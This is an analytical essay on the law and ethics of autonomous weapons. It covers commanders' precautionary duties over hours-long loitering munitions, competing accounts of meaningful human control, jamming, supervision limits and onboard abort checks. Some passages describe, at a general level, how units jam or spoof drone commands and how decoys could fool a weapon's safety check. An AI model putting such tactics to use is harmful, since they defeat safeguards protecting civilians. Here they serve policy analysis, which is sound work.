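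If the attack began only at noon, the commander would still have duties at 06:00, because the duty of constant care covers military operations generally and people who plan an attack have duties before it starts. But the duty to verify the particular trucks would arise when no person was making a decision, so the check would not happen unless the drone did it. The ICRC's view avoids this gap by placing all of these duties on the commander at 06:00, which is the main practical reason to prefer it.

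Whether strikes count as one attack or several affects proportionality. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, say that the military advantage should be judged for an attack as a whole. Suppose the drone destroys three troop trucks without harming any civilians, then destroys a fourth and kills ten civilians beside it. The ten deaths are weighed against the advantage of destroying all four trucks if this is one attack, but only the fourth truck if it is four attacks.

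The ICRC would consider the strikes together only if they were connected, for example as parts of an operation to disable an air defence system. Otherwise, each strike must be lawful on its own. This prevents a commander from using several successful strikes to excuse a disproportionate one because the same drone made them all.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under the protocol, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that they would hit something other than a military objective, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose a patrol reports at 10:00 that residents are leaving the village by road. A commander who can still communicate with the drone must call it off or keep it away from those roads. Schmitt and Thurnher foresee operators making similar adjustments by changing a weapon's settings remotely after reports of displaced civilians.

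If there is no radio link, the commander can do nothing about the report. Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field cannon, once they are under way, and says that attackers must keep applying the law until launch. Yet he also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. These statements are hard to reconcile for a Harpy without a radio link or a camera. Nobody could recall it after launch, as with a missile. Its own sensors would let it break off the attack if the radar went silent, but not if refugees arrived.

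The ICRC holds that the duty continues while the weapon is active, and that attackers should keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible. But nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and nothing can "become apparent" to a commander who has no way of seeing the area. If this were the only rule, commanders who left themselves no way to observe the area would have the fewest obligations.

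Commanders have a duty to choose suitable weapons. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not itself excuse a failure to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If another weapon would let someone intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, take a similar view. They consider an autonomous weapon unlawful if it can be expected to harm more civilians than a human-controlled weapon that is just as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator.

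At 06:00, then, a commander who has an equally effective drone with a camera and an operator should use it if it is likely to spare civilians. If enemy jamming would probably cut the operator's link to it, the autonomous drone may be lawful. If the autonomous drone had much better sensors and would probably kill fewer civilians, the commander might have to choose it.

### How certain the commander has to be

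The best objection to the ICRC's argument is that it seems to demand a certainty that is impossible in war. The ICRC says users must "ensure that any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. But if each of the drone's four strikes independently has a 99% chance of hitting a lawful target, the chance that all four do is only about 96%. People who fire artillery can't guarantee that every shell will hit a lawful target either.

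Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law always holds both people and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. Doubt about a target rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. SIPRI likewise found that states seem to agree that the law doesn't require absolute certainty. The law sets no maximum failure rate, and proposed standards such as "reasonably certain" or "sufficient assurance" don't specify how much doubt is permissible. A 1987 commentary on the protocol is stricter about identifying targets, and says that commanders must seek more information even if there is only slight doubt.

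The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher are closer than the word "ensure" suggests. The ICRC limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes, and elsewhere writes of a user being "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Schmitt and Thurnher call time a "particularly critical issue". They say the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it, because knowledge of daily life in the area may be out of date. They also think autonomous weapons arguably need a time limit, since few areas are always free of civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher are two of the leading defenders of these weapons, so their accepting this is good evidence that the time gap is legally relevant under existing rules.

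Experts at SIPRI's workshop disagreed about what a commander has to foresee. Some thought it was enough to know the type of target and the area, while others thought the commander must also know when and where each strike will happen. On the stricter view, almost any weapon that searches for its own targets would be unlawful. The United States takes the more permissive view. It holds that a commander may use a weapon against specific targets that were unknown at activation, as long as the weapon applies force only within its programmed target profile and a predetermined area.

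In the truck case, a drone that attacks only trucks of the right shape, inside the area the commander chose, meets both conditions and still kills the families. The conditions protect civilians only if the target profile distinguishes their trucks from the army's, or if the commander has good reason to think civilian trucks will stay away.

Even then, the strike may be a lawful accident. According to SIPRI, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker had taken due care, though the exact standard of care is unclear. The same deaths at noon could therefore have different legal consequences:

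- If the authorities had announced an evacuation for 11:00 and the commander's staff knew, the launch was very probably unlawful.
- If civilians had left the area weeks earlier and the families came from elsewhere after an unexpected disaster, the commander may have broken no rule.
- If the fighting was one village away and people had fled each time it came closer, a six-hour search would be hard to defend. A 20-minute search of a road that a reconnaissance drone had just found free of civilians might be lawful.

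The United States and the United Kingdom have argued that existing law can deal with such cases. In 2019, Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In his view, treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is only one useful way to do so. The British government said that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing rules were inadequate, and that weapons that could not comply with them were already illegal to use. Jensen quotes both statements with approval.

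Sassòli is harder to place on either side, since he identifies both advantages and unresolved questions in autonomous weapons. He writes that a system must constantly receive updated information about military advantage to determine what is a military objective and apply the proportionality principle. A drone that has been out of contact since 06:00 does not meet that condition. He also thinks lawyers must redefine which precautions count as feasible when an attack uses an autonomous weapon.

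The ICRC agrees that rigorous legal reviews under existing law should already lead states to impose many of the limits it wants. It argues for a treaty partly because states disagree about what the present rules require. This disagreement matters most in cases like the village near the fighting, where two careful military lawyers could give the commander opposite advice. A fixed time limit would settle the matter before launch, but it could prohibit attacks that existing law probably allows, such as a long search for warships in an empty stretch of ocean.

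## Does a decision made hours earlier still count as human control?

A commander can obey the law and still have little influence over what a weapon does. Many states and campaigners therefore apply a further standard, meaningful human control, which concerns how much a person must know about a use of force and how much they must be able to affect it. The phrase comes from a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. People disagree about what the standard requires. Some treat it as a way to keep weapons within existing law, while others want it to apply even to weapons that could be used within that law.

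*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of SIPRI and the ICRC, raises the concern that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. The distance in time can be hours, days or even months. The distance in space means the user is uncertain where in the search area the weapon will strike, and the distance in understanding means the user does not know who or what it will hit.

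The distance in understanding seems to matter most. It separates an autonomous weapon from a cruise missile, which can also fly for hours, and Boulanin and colleagues consider this difference fundamental.

They also worry that users will feel less responsible and shift the blame to the machine, an effect known as a "moral buffer". The research they cite for this is about software that helps people make decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about someone who launches a munition and waits.

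### The strict standard and the thrown rock

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control set a demanding standard at a CCW meeting in Geneva. According to ICRAC (2014), meaningful control requires at least three things:

- The commander has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and can perceive and react to any change since planning the attack.
- The commander takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to attack it and the likely side effects.
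- There is a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

A munition without a radio link fails this test as soon as it leaves the launcher, however long it flies. ICRAC said, however, that automatic guns that shoot down incoming shells and missiles may be acceptable, because they work in predictable surroundings and people watch them constantly and can shut them down.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reply that hardly any weapon in history has met these conditions. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, and only modern technology lets commanders redirect or abort a projectile in flight. They argue that if a definition of control excludes the sling, it is little help in identifying what is new about autonomous weapons.

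Their own definition is more permissive. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. By this definition, people control "fire and forget" missiles, because a trained operator understands how the missile will behave in particular surroundings and what its limits are.

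Horowitz and Scharre also use an example, which they credit to Peter Asaro, to show that a decision made at the last second can be worthless. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the targets. A commander who spends a morning studying an area before launching a munition has far more control, even if the strike comes hours later.

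### When the weapon also chooses the target

The projectile objection is convincing against the demand that someone must always be able to abort, but much less convincing as a defence of weapons that search for targets. In Horowitz and Scharre's examples of human control today, a person either chooses the target or supervises the weapon and can switch it off.

| | Someone can stop it after activation | Nobody can stop it after activation |
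|---|---|---|
| A person chose the target | Missile with a working radio link | Thrown rock; "fire and forget" missile |
| The weapon chooses the target | Ship's automatic gun with a crew watching | Harpy without a radio link |

People have long accepted the other three kinds of weapon, but that does not show that humans control the Harpy. Someone who throws a rock doesn't know whether a passer-by will step into its path, but at least knows the target.

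A crew that fires at a radar ten minutes away has to judge what will happen around one site for those ten minutes. If a Harpy searches for four hours over an area with 20 possible radar sites, its crew has to judge what will happen around all 20 for four hours, or 80 site-hours in total. By this rough measure, the Harpy's crew has 480 times as much to foresee. The risk is not 480 times as high, because the Harpy can strike only once and most of those hours may be uneventful. But the crew doesn't know which site and which minute will matter.

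A four-hour search of empty ocean may therefore meet Horowitz and Scharre's proposed definition, while the same search near a town probably would not. They do not specify how long information remains sufficient, but they include time limits among the measures that help keep a weapon controllable.

### The archer

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares two archers. The expert senses the changing wind, waits for a lull and shoots. The novice also wants to hit the bullseye, but shoots rashly and lacks the skill to hit it. Only the expert has meaningful control, although neither can redirect the arrow after releasing it.

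The example supports the idea that a person can exercise control entirely through what they do beforehand. The philosopher Kate Devitt adds that control depends on how long the arrow takes to land and what might disturb it on the way. An archer who feels a lull in the wind can rely on it for a second or two, but not for an hour.

Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its course. Nobody controls this arrow in flight, but it still does what the archer intended. In another case, a child walks into a targeted building after launch. She writes that for most of history people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew. A projectile that could detect the child and break off its attack seems better, but she leaves open whether it would still be under meaningful human control.

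None of these projectiles selects its own target. Skill with a bow would not help an archer whose arrow circled over a wood for four hours and then dropped on the first thing with antlers. The archer would need to know who walks in the wood in the afternoon and what else the arrow might misidentify as antlers. An expert could know both well enough in a fenced deer park, but probably not in a public forest.

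### The chance to refrain

A person who fires at the last moment can also decide not to. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that this ability to refuse an order distinguishes human agency from a machine's. Soldiers have often not fired on an enemy they were ordered to attack. If no person is involved when the weapon strikes, nobody can revise the decision to kill.

Boulanin and colleagues make a similar point about mercy, which people sometimes show even when the law does not require it. They argue that programming a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not replace human mercy, because a person can adapt to circumstances that no programmer thought of.

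Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although Devitt notes that an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. If a commander had launched a weapon that morning against anyone on that hillside who was transmitting to the Taliban, the order could have sounded reasonable, and the commander might never have thought of a child. The reason to hold fire was obvious to the soldiers only because they could see her.

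Leveringhaus claims only that killing enemy combatants can be undesirable even when it is permissible, because under the usual ethics of war they have no right to be spared. He also accepts that modern weapons had already made it difficult to reconsider. In the Kosovo war, NATO bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, he thinks this could outweigh the loss of human agency. His argument raises the standard for justifying their use but doesn't rule them out.

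The length of the delay matters, though Leveringhaus does not spell out how. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet takes about half a minute to fall, so a pilot can reconsider until half a minute before impact. With a munition that searches for up to four hours, the last chance to reconsider may come four hours before the strike, and any reason for mercy that appears after that comes too late. But a person at the trigger may fire out of fear or anger when the original plan called for restraint. Leveringhaus gives no figures for how often soldiers spare lawful targets, so it is hard to know how many lives the chance to refrain saves.

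Several organisations want a human decision tied to each attack. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) called for meaningful human control "over every individual attack". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack, and lists the period of operation among the relevant factors. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) stresses prudential judgment, the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. A commander cannot exercise that judgment at launch if the situation does not exist yet.

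A strict version of this view would require a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues note that this would generally make autonomous weapons unacceptable, except perhaps against unoccupied military targets such as incoming missiles.

### Control as a response to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that control does not have to be close to the strike in time or space. It proposes two conditions instead, called tracking and tracing.

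A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This partly depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different. For example, the system should detect whether children are at the target, and its behaviour should change if their presence changes what the responsible people have reason to do. Software may detect them, and its reliability need only reach a reasonable threshold.

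Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to decide responsibly at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

Tracking helps explain why the same munition can seem controlled in one place and uncontrolled in another. The Harpy responds to a radar going silent, but not to refugees arriving beside the radar. Where refugees cannot arrive, this limitation does no harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can improve control by changing the surroundings to prevent difficult cases, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. A gap of several hours is therefore compatible with control if the weapon can detect any change that would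 matter, or if no such change is likely.

A commander's own reasons can also change. If a commander launches a munition at 09:00 and agrees to a ceasefire at noon, a strike at 13:00 still reflects the commander's reasons at 09:00. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a scale of human reasons that runs from values and norms to plans and intentions. Intentions are the closest to the action and often the closest in time. The 13:00 strike could fit the commander's values and the morning's plan but contradict the commander's intentions since noon.

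The same paper relays a criticism that "tracking" is ambiguous, since it could mean tracking what people have in mind or tracking the facts that count for or against an action. The difference could matter a great deal after a sudden ceasefire. If the commander has not yet heard of it, a strike would match what the commander has in mind but conflict with the most important fact.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons weighed against each other may not favour a single action. If a bus stops near an important radar, two careful commanders might decide differently without either being clearly wrong. A person who is watching can make the choice and explain it afterwards, whereas someone writing a rule before launch has to settle all such cases without having seen them.

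Tracing is also demanding in practice. Roorda argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control before an attack, but doubt that commanders currently understand the technology well enough. Before launch, a general would have to judge how accurate the weapon was, whether it could follow the law in that area, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, how quickly staff could switch it off, and how well they were trained.

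### Signing a directive in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for a system that will be out of contact. The commander who signs would take responsibility for what the system does. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, which patients can sign to set out which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

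The commander would first spend a long time working through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would speed up simulations of slow missions, such as a long underwater patrol, so that they could follow the important decisions without losing concentration. The directive would then describe what the weapon can do, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. During the mission, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and record its actions.

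The strongest case for making decisions hours earlier is that they can be better than late ones. A rested team with three weeks to think may well choose more wisely than a tired officer with ten seconds. Devitt also points out that people can feel responsible for the results of their actions long afterward, as gardeners do when they harvest what they planted six months before. If she is right, careful preparation might counteract the moral buffer.

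Advance care directives have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but Devitt acknowledges much evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and it is extremely difficult to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She thinks planning for machines may be easier, because people can limit what a machine does and it cannot change its mind about the agreement. Leveringhaus, however, worries about this inability to change course.

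Another problem with the comparison is that doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive in light of what is happening at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander who signs a directive puts other people in danger. Devitt replies that commanders risk blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks are real, but they are not the same as the risk of death that the commander imposes on others.

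### Designers, planners and operators

In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Lena Trabucco argues that people look for human control too late in a weapon's life. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone asks its operator for permission to strike, but with one second left it fires while the operator is still deciding, and kills six noncombatants.

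Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Someone must also have decided, perhaps years earlier, to let it fire without an answer, and that was probably the most important decision in the story.

Spreading control in this way makes early decisions better informed. Designers can prepare for fog or decoys that a commander might not think of, and planners can restrict a weapon to the desert or the sea. But Trabucco does not claim that these stages add up to meaningful human control. For a munition without a radio link, all the stages come before launch. Involving more people makes an oversight less likely, but none of them can correct one after launch.

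### When something happens that nobody foresaw

Suppose a commander confirms that an area is free of civilians and launches an anti-radar munition at 09:00. At 11:00 a dam in the next valley fails without warning. At 13:00 the munition, working as designed, dives on a radar and kills evacuees whose buses have stopped beside it.

None of the writers discusses this case, but their views seem to imply the following answers.

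| View | Was the strike under human control? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | No, because the commander could neither see the change nor abort | Probably whoever chose to launch a weapon that nobody could stop |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the commander had enough information at launch | The commander answers for the launch, but the deaths may be an accident |
| Leveringhaus | Not at the end, because nobody could revise the decision | Those who launched the weapon, if the risk was unreasonable |
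| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably not, because the weapon could not respond to the evacuees | Someone who understood this limit and their own responsibility, if there was such a person |
| Devitt | Perhaps, if the directive covered civilians arriving unexpectedly | The people named in the directive, unless they could not have foreseen the event |
| Trabucco | It depends on decisions at every stage | She treats this as a separate question from control |

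Two of these views allow that nobody may be responsible. Devitt follows the common principle that people are not to blame for what they could not have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that arises when knowledge is split between people. The programmers may know that the weapon cannot detect bystanders but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Better training could close that gap, but would not have helped anyone predict the dam failure.

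Leveringhaus thinks talk of a responsibility gap excuses the people who deploy these weapons too easily, because they know that something might go wrong even if they can't know what will go wrong at a particular moment. This argument is more persuasive for a whole campaign than for a single launch. If each launch has a 0.5% chance of ending in a disaster that nobody could have predicted, like the dam failure, a commander who launches one munition can fairly call such a disaster bad luck. But with 200 independent launches, the chance of at least one is 63%, so whoever approved them all should have expected a disaster of this kind.

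Whether approving an autonomous weapon's launch is reckless depends on the place and the weapon. Leveringhaus considers deployment reckless in many of the environments where states have fought over the past 25 years, though perhaps not in extremely remote ones. He bases this partly on the assumption that these weapons behave unpredictably, which is truer of software that learns than of a munition with a fixed list of radar frequencies. Most of the uncertainty about such a munition comes from its surroundings.

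Responsibility may also extend beyond the armed forces. Schieman, who treats war as a collective activity, raises the possibility that many people share the blame for wrongful killing by machines that act on their behalf. This avoids a gap in responsibility, but blame shared among millions may give no individual a reason to be more careful.

Much of the disagreement comes from expecting one person to do several jobs. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to remain the "fail-safe actor", who prevents harm when the weapon goes wrong; the "accountability attractor", who answers for what it does; and the "moral agency enactor", who makes the moral decisions. The commander who launched at 09:00 can still answer for the strike at 13:00, and did make a moral decision, at least about the situations they had considered. But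 the commander cannot save the evacuees, so a decision made four hours earlier does not count as control for the purpose of preventing harm.

The state can still compensate the families if no individual is to blame. Leveringhaus recalls the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was charged with murdering 17 Afghan civilians. The United States paid compensation even though he had acted outside the chain of command.

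Investigators would find it harder to establish whether anyone should have expected the buses. Devitt's directive would require the weapon to provide its records once contact resumes. A single-use munition without a radio link never resumes contact, and the explosion would probably destroy its records. Investigators would have to rely mainly on what the commander wrote down before launch.

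## Can recall, supervision or the weapon's own checks deal with changes?

If the commander had known about the dam failure and had a working radio link to the munition, they could have called off its attack on the radar and saved the evacuees whose buses were beside it. A camera and software that broke off the attack might also have saved them. Engineers can build both safeguards, but each deals with only some of the changes that can happen after launch.

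### A live link with the power to abort

An operator with a working link can call off an attack for any reason they learn of in time, including reasons that the weapon's sensors could not detect. If a ceasefire begins at noon, headquarters can tell the operator, who can then order the munition to crash in an empty field. The operator can do the same if someone phones to report that a warehouse has become a shelter.

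A communications link to a weapon is useless for recalling it if nobody knows that circumstances have changed. Newer Tomahawk missiles can receive orders in flight, but that could not have helped in Minab while the planners still believed the school was part of a naval base.

The link also has to work when it is needed. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for the ability to abort a cyber weapon: 0 if aborting is impossible, 0.5 if it requires a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. By this measure, a Harpy without a radio link would score 0, and a munition with an ordinary radio link would score 0.5 wherever the enemy can jam it. Even 0.5 may overstate the operator's control. A link that works for 95% of a two-hour flight fails for six minutes, and if the enemy has put its jammers around the target,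 those are probably the last six minutes before the strike.

### When the enemy jams the link

A drone's programming determines what it does when jamming cuts it off. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, report that some Russian drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian unit learned to exploit the second kind by jamming a drone until it turns back, pausing until it comes forward again, and repeating this until it runs out of fuel. The unit also posed as the operator and sent false commands, one of which, for a time, made drones disconnect from their real controller and fall to the ground.

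An enemy will try to imitate an abort command. Encryption can make false orders much harder to send, but it doesn't stop jamming.

If a weapon holds fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can protect the target by jamming the signal, but if it attacks anyway, jamming cuts off the only person who could have called off a mistaken strike. In a 2026 paper, ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, accepts that the military case for autonomy is strongest where communications are jammed, but argues that the risks of unintended engagements and escalation are also highest there. That seems right for a weapon that searches for new targets. The risk is smaller for a drone that spends its last ten seconds following a vehicle its operator has already marked.

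Jamming gives militaries a strong incentive to use weapons that can operate without satellite navigation or radio. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, jamming over Kyiv blocks Shaheds that depend on either, but autonomous ones still hit the city. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into use in Ukraine"), Valle (2026) also attributes the spread of software for the final approach on the Ukrainian side to jamming.

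Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries no radio signal. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable lets an operator watch and abort until the end, but it suits short flights to a known area much better than hours of circling over a district.

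A weapon could also be programmed to stop if it loses contact. Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own image software, a human operator, and confirmation from other intelligence. If it loses its links, only the software remains. She suggests that this may not be enough to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw. The enemy can then drive such drones away with a jammer, which a military might accept near a town but probably not in a battle it is losing.

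### What a supervisor has to do in time

Even with a perfect communications link, a person has to use it before the weapon strikes. The ICRC says effective supervision requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so.

Suppose a bus turns into the target's street 15 seconds before impact. The times below are invented, but any supervisor has to complete the steps.

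| Step | Operator watching one munition | Operator watching three |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Understand that it carries civilians and will be in the blast area | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decide to abort | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Get the order to the munition and make it turn away | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |

The first operator saves the passengers with three seconds to spare, but the second acts three seconds too late. Faster radio equipment could cut the second operator's delay by a second or two at most. Assigning fewer munitions to each operator would help much more.

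ARI estimates that people need at least roughly three seconds to form even a minimally useful picture of a situation, and that they continue to gain understanding up to about seven. It therefore proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. The figures draw partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Most drivers have years of practice at reading traffic, so someone looking at an unfamiliar street through a munition's camera may well need longer.

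Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war involved the Patriot, an American air defence system. In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the operator had less than ten seconds to act. The Army then put its launchers on standby so that they would fire only after a deliberate human step. An officer who was in a position to prevent the second accident triggered it by mistake. The officer ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. According to an analysis that ARI cites, the officer either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure.

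A loitering munition usually gives its supervisor much more time than a Patriot does. The supervisor is more likely to have trouble staying attentive, because they may watch empty fields for three hours before anything happens. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) lists fatigue among the problems of supervision, along with machine speed and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. It warns that people can appear to supervise when they have given up independent judgement.

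Gradual changes are particularly easy to miss. In a medical study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic system that became less reliable over time. Afterwards, only six reported having noticed. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change. Participants' average trust in the system still fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on the study's scale. In the group that made a diagnosis before seeing the system's advice, confidence in their own first answers also fell, although those answers had not become worse. Some of them may have blamed themselves for the system's errors. An operator whose target recognition software slowly gets worse as fog thickens could make the same mistake, though reading medical cases is a very different job.

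The evidence on over-trust is more mixed than people often suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks resembling their real work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A trained munition crew may therefore be less prone to over-trust than the average experiment suggests. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives reasons to expect officers to be especially prone to it, including the pressure to decide quickly and a lack of training in AI.

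Requiring supervision does not make it effective. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. The paper proposes paying more attention to the stopping mechanism, which has to work after the ordinary safeguards have failed and need not involve a person.

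### Approval before each strike

A weapon that an operator can only abort will still strike if the operator is asleep, distracted or cut off by jamming, while one that needs approval will not. Requiring repeated approval also shortens the time between the last approval and the strike to a few seconds, as with the camera-equipped Harop.

The delay often does little harm. Scharre points out that people would only need to authorise the weapon's targets, not steer it. Ten seconds hardly matter when a munition has been circling for two hours, though they could be fatal to the crew of a ship under missile attack.

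An operator who must approve an attack can catch changes that are visible in the image or that the operator has heard about, including a ceasefire. The operator can't see a family inside a covered truck, and may approve an error in a hurry. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones in combat. If a drone's software rapidly produces a list of targets that includes a civilian aircraft, the pilot may overlook the aircraft in the rush.

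Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a mathematical model of how much a person contributes to the result of a decision shared with a machine. They found that the contribution is often small even when the person has important functions. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the operator sees only the image the software analysed. The operator rejects three of the wrong targets and two of the right ones. The operator has formally approved 95 strikes but changed only five outcomes, and seven wrong strikes remain.

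Douer and Meyer's model assumes stable conditions and leaves out timing, so it does not cover cases where the operator has information that the software lacks, which is when approval is most valuable. An operator who learned five minutes ago that a truce has begun can reject all 100 targets, but the software would not have rejected any of them for that reason. A military that wants approval to matter should therefore give operators a second source of information, such as a separate drone's view or a direct line to headquarters.

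### A weapon that asks again when conditions differ

Constant contact is hard to maintain, so a weapon could act alone under the conditions its commander considered and request new approval if those conditions change. The ICRC discusses two related safeguards. One would always alert the operator in time to intervene before an attack. The other would deactivate the system if it entered an unknown environment.

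A munition can easily check some conditions, such as the time and its approximate location. If the commander expected one vehicle at a site and the munition detects five, it can request approval. Such simple limits are reliable, but they only cover changes that somebody thought of before launch.

Recognising that a scene is unfamiliar is much harder. ARI warns that under distribution shift, when conditions differ from the training data, targeting software can be confident and wrong, and neither the operator nor the system can reliably detect the error at the time. Its example is Maven, an American military image-analysis system trained mostly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. Maven was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images from there. Its users could discover the problem and fix it over time, which a munition in the air cannot do.

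Engineers have methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but these miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some familiar ones. A munition might pass over 200 scenes, four of them unfamiliar, with a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones. If it asks an operator for approval whenever the detector flags a scene, it will make an average of 3.6 justified requests and 9.8 unnecessary ones, so nearly three quarters of its requests will be false alarms. An operator who receives these requests all day may begin to approve them without examining them. A less sensitive detector would interrupt the operator less often but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

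Even a perfect detector would miss dangerous changes that look normal, such as an army truck that now carries a family.

The weapon also needs a rule for what to do if no one answers. Stopping is usually the safest choice, but the ICRC gives the counterexample of a self-driving car that stops at once on a busy highway. Similarly, a munition that aborts its attack over a town still has to come down somewhere with its warhead on board.

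### The child who walks into the building

An onboard check needs no link, so jamming cannot defeat it. The best case for one is Devitt's example of a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. If a projectile could abort, adjust its payload or change course, she writes, "preventing harms seems just". She even considers a weapon that calculates which corner of the building it should hit to do the least harm.

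If two missiles are otherwise identical, the one that can detect the child and turn away is better. But a weapon can have this ability without choosing its own targets: a person can select the building, and the missile's software can be limited to calling off the strike. The example is therefore a strong argument for onboard abort systems but a much weaker one for autonomous weapon systems.

The sensor must also have the target in view at the right time. If a missile flies for 30 minutes and its camera can view the entrance only for the last 20 seconds, the camera has about a 1% chance of capturing a child who enters at a random moment during the flight. Otherwise, it shows a building with nobody outside. A munition that had been circling overhead with a camera might have detected the child going in, if its software could recognise a child from that height.

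A weapon's camera cannot detect a ceasefire, and it might not show that a barracks became a hospital last week or that the commander no longer needs a bridge destroyed because the enemy has already retreated. Someone could broadcast this information to the weapon, but the weapon would then depend on a communications link again.

An enemy can also exploit the check. In another of Devitt's examples, an adversary feeds false data to a tank crew to convince them that civilians are in front of a military target. Dummies or a projected image might fool a munition in the same way. If such tricks stopped many attacks, a military would be tempted to make the software less cautious, which would put real children at greater risk.

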